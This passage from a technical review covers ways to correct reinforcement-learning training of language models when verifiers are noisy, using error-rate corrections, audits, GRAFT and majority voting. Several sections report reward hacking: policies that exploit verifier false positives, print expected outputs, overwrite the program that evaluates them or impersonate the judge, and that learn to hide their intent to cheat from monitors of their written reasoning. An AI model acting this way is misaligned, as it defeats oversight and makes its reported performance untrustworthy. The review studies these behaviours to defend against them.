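| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 2.0% / 39.2% | Dr. GRPO | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS (code) | 53% / 23.3% | Dr. GRPO | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS (code) | 53% / 23.3% | Dr. GRPO | 8.6% | 8.7% |

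Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, but most of the gains may be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran the correction with GRPO and the first reward model but without the adjusted standard deviation, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. They take this as evidence that the adjustment is necessary. But by their own algebra, GRPO cancels the unadjusted correction, so the two runs should have behaved alike. The 3.7-point difference is therefore probably due to chance, and only the two Llama gains on GSM8K are larger.

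### Correcting with only the false-negative rate

The second method of Cai and colleagues, the forward correction, needs only the FNR. It changes the weight of each response in the update instead of reconstructing the reward. Suitable weights are FNR for an accepted response and −(1 − FNR) for a rejected one, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the running example. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right solution and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one.

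The policy therefore learns by making wrong solutions less likely. Because probabilities must add up to 1, this has the same average effect as making right solutions more likely with a weight of +0.7. Since this version doesn't divide by J, its weights never exceed 1 in size. This helps explain why Cai and colleagues found it more stable under heavy noise.

These weights equal the verifier's reward minus a constant, 1 − FNR. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, so if the errors are random, the forward correction doesn't change the direction of learning either. It can help only by changing the noise in the updates, their size, or how they interact with the rest of GRPO.

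A small language model can estimate the FNR during training by rechecking a sample of the rule checker's rejections, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 rollouts, and the model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejections and judges 10 correct. That suggests the checker wrongly rejected about 100 of the 600. If all 400 acceptances are correct, the FNR is 100 / 500 = 20%. The small model's own mistakes affect this estimate. If it also accepted 5% of wrong solutions, the expected estimate would rise to about 24%.

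Gupta and Joshi report that when the planted false negatives depended on the answer's format, training with the forward correction gave a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. They also found that uncorrected noise damaged abilities outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

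When rechecking takes little compute, however, it makes more sense to recheck every rejection, as TinyV does, than to estimate the average rate of wrong rejections, because rechecking identifies which rejected solutions were right.

### Why these corrections fail on wrong labels

An average error rate hides the damage when some answer keys are wrong. Let J be the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose half of the prompts have correct labels and a J of 1. The other half have wrong labels, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and no right ones, so J is −0.1. The average J is 0.45. Dividing all rewards by 0.45 makes every update 2.2 times as large, including the updates that teach wrong answers.

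Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction, using the true error rates, and four other modifications of GRPO with half of the labels wrong. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every test set, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. On the database-query tasks with human labelling errors, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected labels. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, did significantly worse with the forward correction than without it.

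*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong label influences training only if the policy can produce answers that match it. Developers with limited time could therefore start by reviewing the labels of prompts with at least one accepted rollout. But even rare matches can do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as labels, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points less accurate than before training. If only one rollout in a group of 16 matched the random label, it would have received an advantage of +3.87.

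Both corrections also assume that the policy can't learn to trigger the verifier's errors. In the running example, a response that always triggers a false positive would get a backward-corrected reward of +1.29, more than the average of 1 for a correct solution. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against such errors.

### Using audits to push the policy away from accepted errors

Moya and colleagues use audits, which give the true labels of individual responses, both to detect errors and to correct training. They prove that an update based on the training record alone can't be guaranteed to make wrong responses that the verifier accepts rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

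Once an audit has shown that some accepted responses are wrong, the obvious step is to lower their probability. But responses share parameters, so this can also lower the probability of right responses. The projected audit correction avoids this by removing the part of the change that would affect the overall acceptance rate:

u = −λ · [g_H − (g_H · g_R / ‖g_R‖²) · g_R]

Here g_R is the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, g_H the direction that raises the probability of the audited wrong responses fastest, and λ the strength of the correction. Training adds u to the ordinary update. Because u is orthogonal to g_R, it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. If the verifier accepts every correct response, all the probability that u takes from accepted wrong responses must go to correct ones.

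Suppose a model has two parameters, g_H is (0.5, 0.3) and the matching direction for right responses is (0.5, −0.3). Their sum, g_R, is (1, 0). With λ = 10, the probabilities change at these rates:

| Training | Accepted wrong responses | Right responses | All accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Correction without the projection | −2.9 | −1.1 | −4.0 |
| Projected correction | −0.4 | +1.4 | +1.0 |

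Moya and colleagues tested the method on their digit-replacement task, where the verifier had accepted 99.4% of responses by the end of training with plain GRPO, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. These are averages over five runs.

The proof assumes exact gradients, a verifier with no false negatives, and audits that cover every accepted error the policy can produce. It also requires that enough of the correction remain after the projection. If g_H and g_R point the same way, the projection removes the entire correction, leaving nothing to oppose the errors.

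Auditing a quarter of the responses violated the coverage assumption, but the method still worked. This is probably because the task encouraged one kind of error, copying the wrong answer from the prompt, so a few audits were enough to find the direction that suppresses it. A test suite with hundreds of unrelated gaps would be much harder to cover.

A simpler method would use the same audits to remove the reward from each response that fails. With a quarter of responses audited, copying would still earn, on average, 75% of the reward for a right answer. The main language-model experiment compares the projected correction only with plain GRPO, so it doesn't show how much the projection adds over this simpler method.

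Auditing at full scale also requires many labels. DeepSeek-AI used 32 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, which gives 512 responses. If the verifier accepts half of them, auditing a quarter of the acceptances takes 64 labels per step, or 64,000 over 1,000 steps. People could hardly supply that many, so the auditor would have to be a slower, more accurate verifier.

### Penalising cheating can hide it

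Developers often have a monitor, such as a keyword filter or a model judge, that detects some cheating, and they can penalise the responses it flags. If the monitor detects edits to the test files but misses programs that simply print the expected outputs, the penalty removes the incentive to edit the files but leaves printing the outputs at full reward, so training favours printing them. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) cites policies that learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to detect, and others that impersonated the judge.

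Penalising a model's written reasoning can have the same effect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Judging the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore caution against putting such pressure on written reasoning.

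Penalties based on a model's internal activity may be harder to evade. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program evaluating its code. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts and reduced the advantage of rollouts that showed it strongly. The share of rollouts that cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and accuracy rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, but the experiment covered only one exploit.

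### Confining cheating to removable parameters

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that adds a set of new parameters, called an adapter, to the model. When a monitor flags a response, GRAFT doesn't penalise it, and the update from that response changes only the adapter. Developers remove the adapter after training and keep the rest of the model.

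Because a flagged response keeps its reward, evading the monitor earns the policy no extra reward. Removing the adapter can also stop cheating that the monitor never flagged, plausibly because the adapter learns to cheat early from the flagged examples. Unflagged responses that cheat in a similar way would then already be likely, so they would put less pressure on the other parameters to learn the same behaviour.

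Cloud reports that GRAFT reduced or eliminated the unintended behaviour in models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and that the models still improved at the intended tasks. In the same environments, models trained with penalties learned to cheat in undetected ways. A test on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, trained it to imitate another model's recorded solutions, some of which contained cheating. This shows that GRAFT can separate cheating from useful skills in a bigger model, but not how well it would work while such a model searches for new exploits itself.

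Hu, Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used only small models and simple monitors. If the monitor misses an entire kind of cheating that has little in common with what it flags, the adapter may not absorb that cheating. The adapter also learns from honest solutions that the monitor wrongly flags, and developers lose some of that learning when they remove the adapter. If the policy generates its rollouts with the adapter switched on, it may eventually cheat so often that the rest of the model has few honest solutions to learn from.

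The method seems to need at least some labelled examples of cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried to do without them by setting up the adapter in advance to represent cheating. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, whereas earlier methods with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

### Training with very little trusted checking

When there is no answer key, a developer can reward each rollout whose answer matches the most common one in its group. Gupta and Joshi report that training on a small set with this majority-vote reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024.

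But the reward measures agreement, so it also reinforces common mistakes. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35%, and other answers 20%. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, and each win makes the policy more likely to give it again. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems.

In longer runs on full training sets, He and colleagues (2026) found that every reward they derived from the model itself eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one majority-vote run fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Damage can appear before average accuracy drops. In another study, across three models, 21.6% of problems became unsolvable for the policy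 and only 0.7% became newly solvable, although accuracy with one attempt stayed level or rose.

JURY-RL translates the majority answer into a formal statement and rewards agreement only if it can prove the statement in Lean. Checking one answer per group takes far fewer proofs than checking every rollout. Gupta and Joshi report that, for three starting models, training this way nearly matched training with correct answer keys. One of the models averaged 35.40 over nine test sets with JURY-RL and 35.56 with answer keys. However, only 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were right, and it works only for problems that a program can translate into Lean.

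How a developer uses scarce checks also matters. Labelling 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, using a verifier with a precision of 25% to 39% to adjust the weight of each vote helped, but using it to discard votes made the results worse. Occasional outside information can be enough if it regularly counteracts the policy's most common mistakes, as when training alternates between a flawed verifier and a perfect one.

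### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Errors it addresses | Information needed | Main cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | Random errors | Both error rates | Thousands of labels, more as J falls | 4B policy with planted errors, 1B with real reward models |
| Forward correction | Random errors, mainly false negatives | False-negative rate | Rechecking about 10% of rejections | Up to 685B on wrong labels, where it didn't reliably help |
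| Projected audit correction | False positives, including exploitable ones | True labels of accepted responses | Continuous audits | 0.5B policy on one artificial task |
| GRAFT | Cheating, including some that the monitor misses | A monitor that catches some of it | Monitoring every response, plus extra parameters | 8B with reinforcement learning, 32B with imitation |
| Majority vote with proofs | Missing answer keys | A proof of the majority answer | Translation and proof search for each prompt | Three models on nine mathematics and general test sets |

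Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together, and only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. A developer therefore has to identify the main kind of error before choosing a remedy. If the labels are wrong, methods that adjust for average error rates can't replace correcting them. If the policy has started to exploit false positives, audits or GRAFT are more promising, but the developer would first need to test either one at their own scale.
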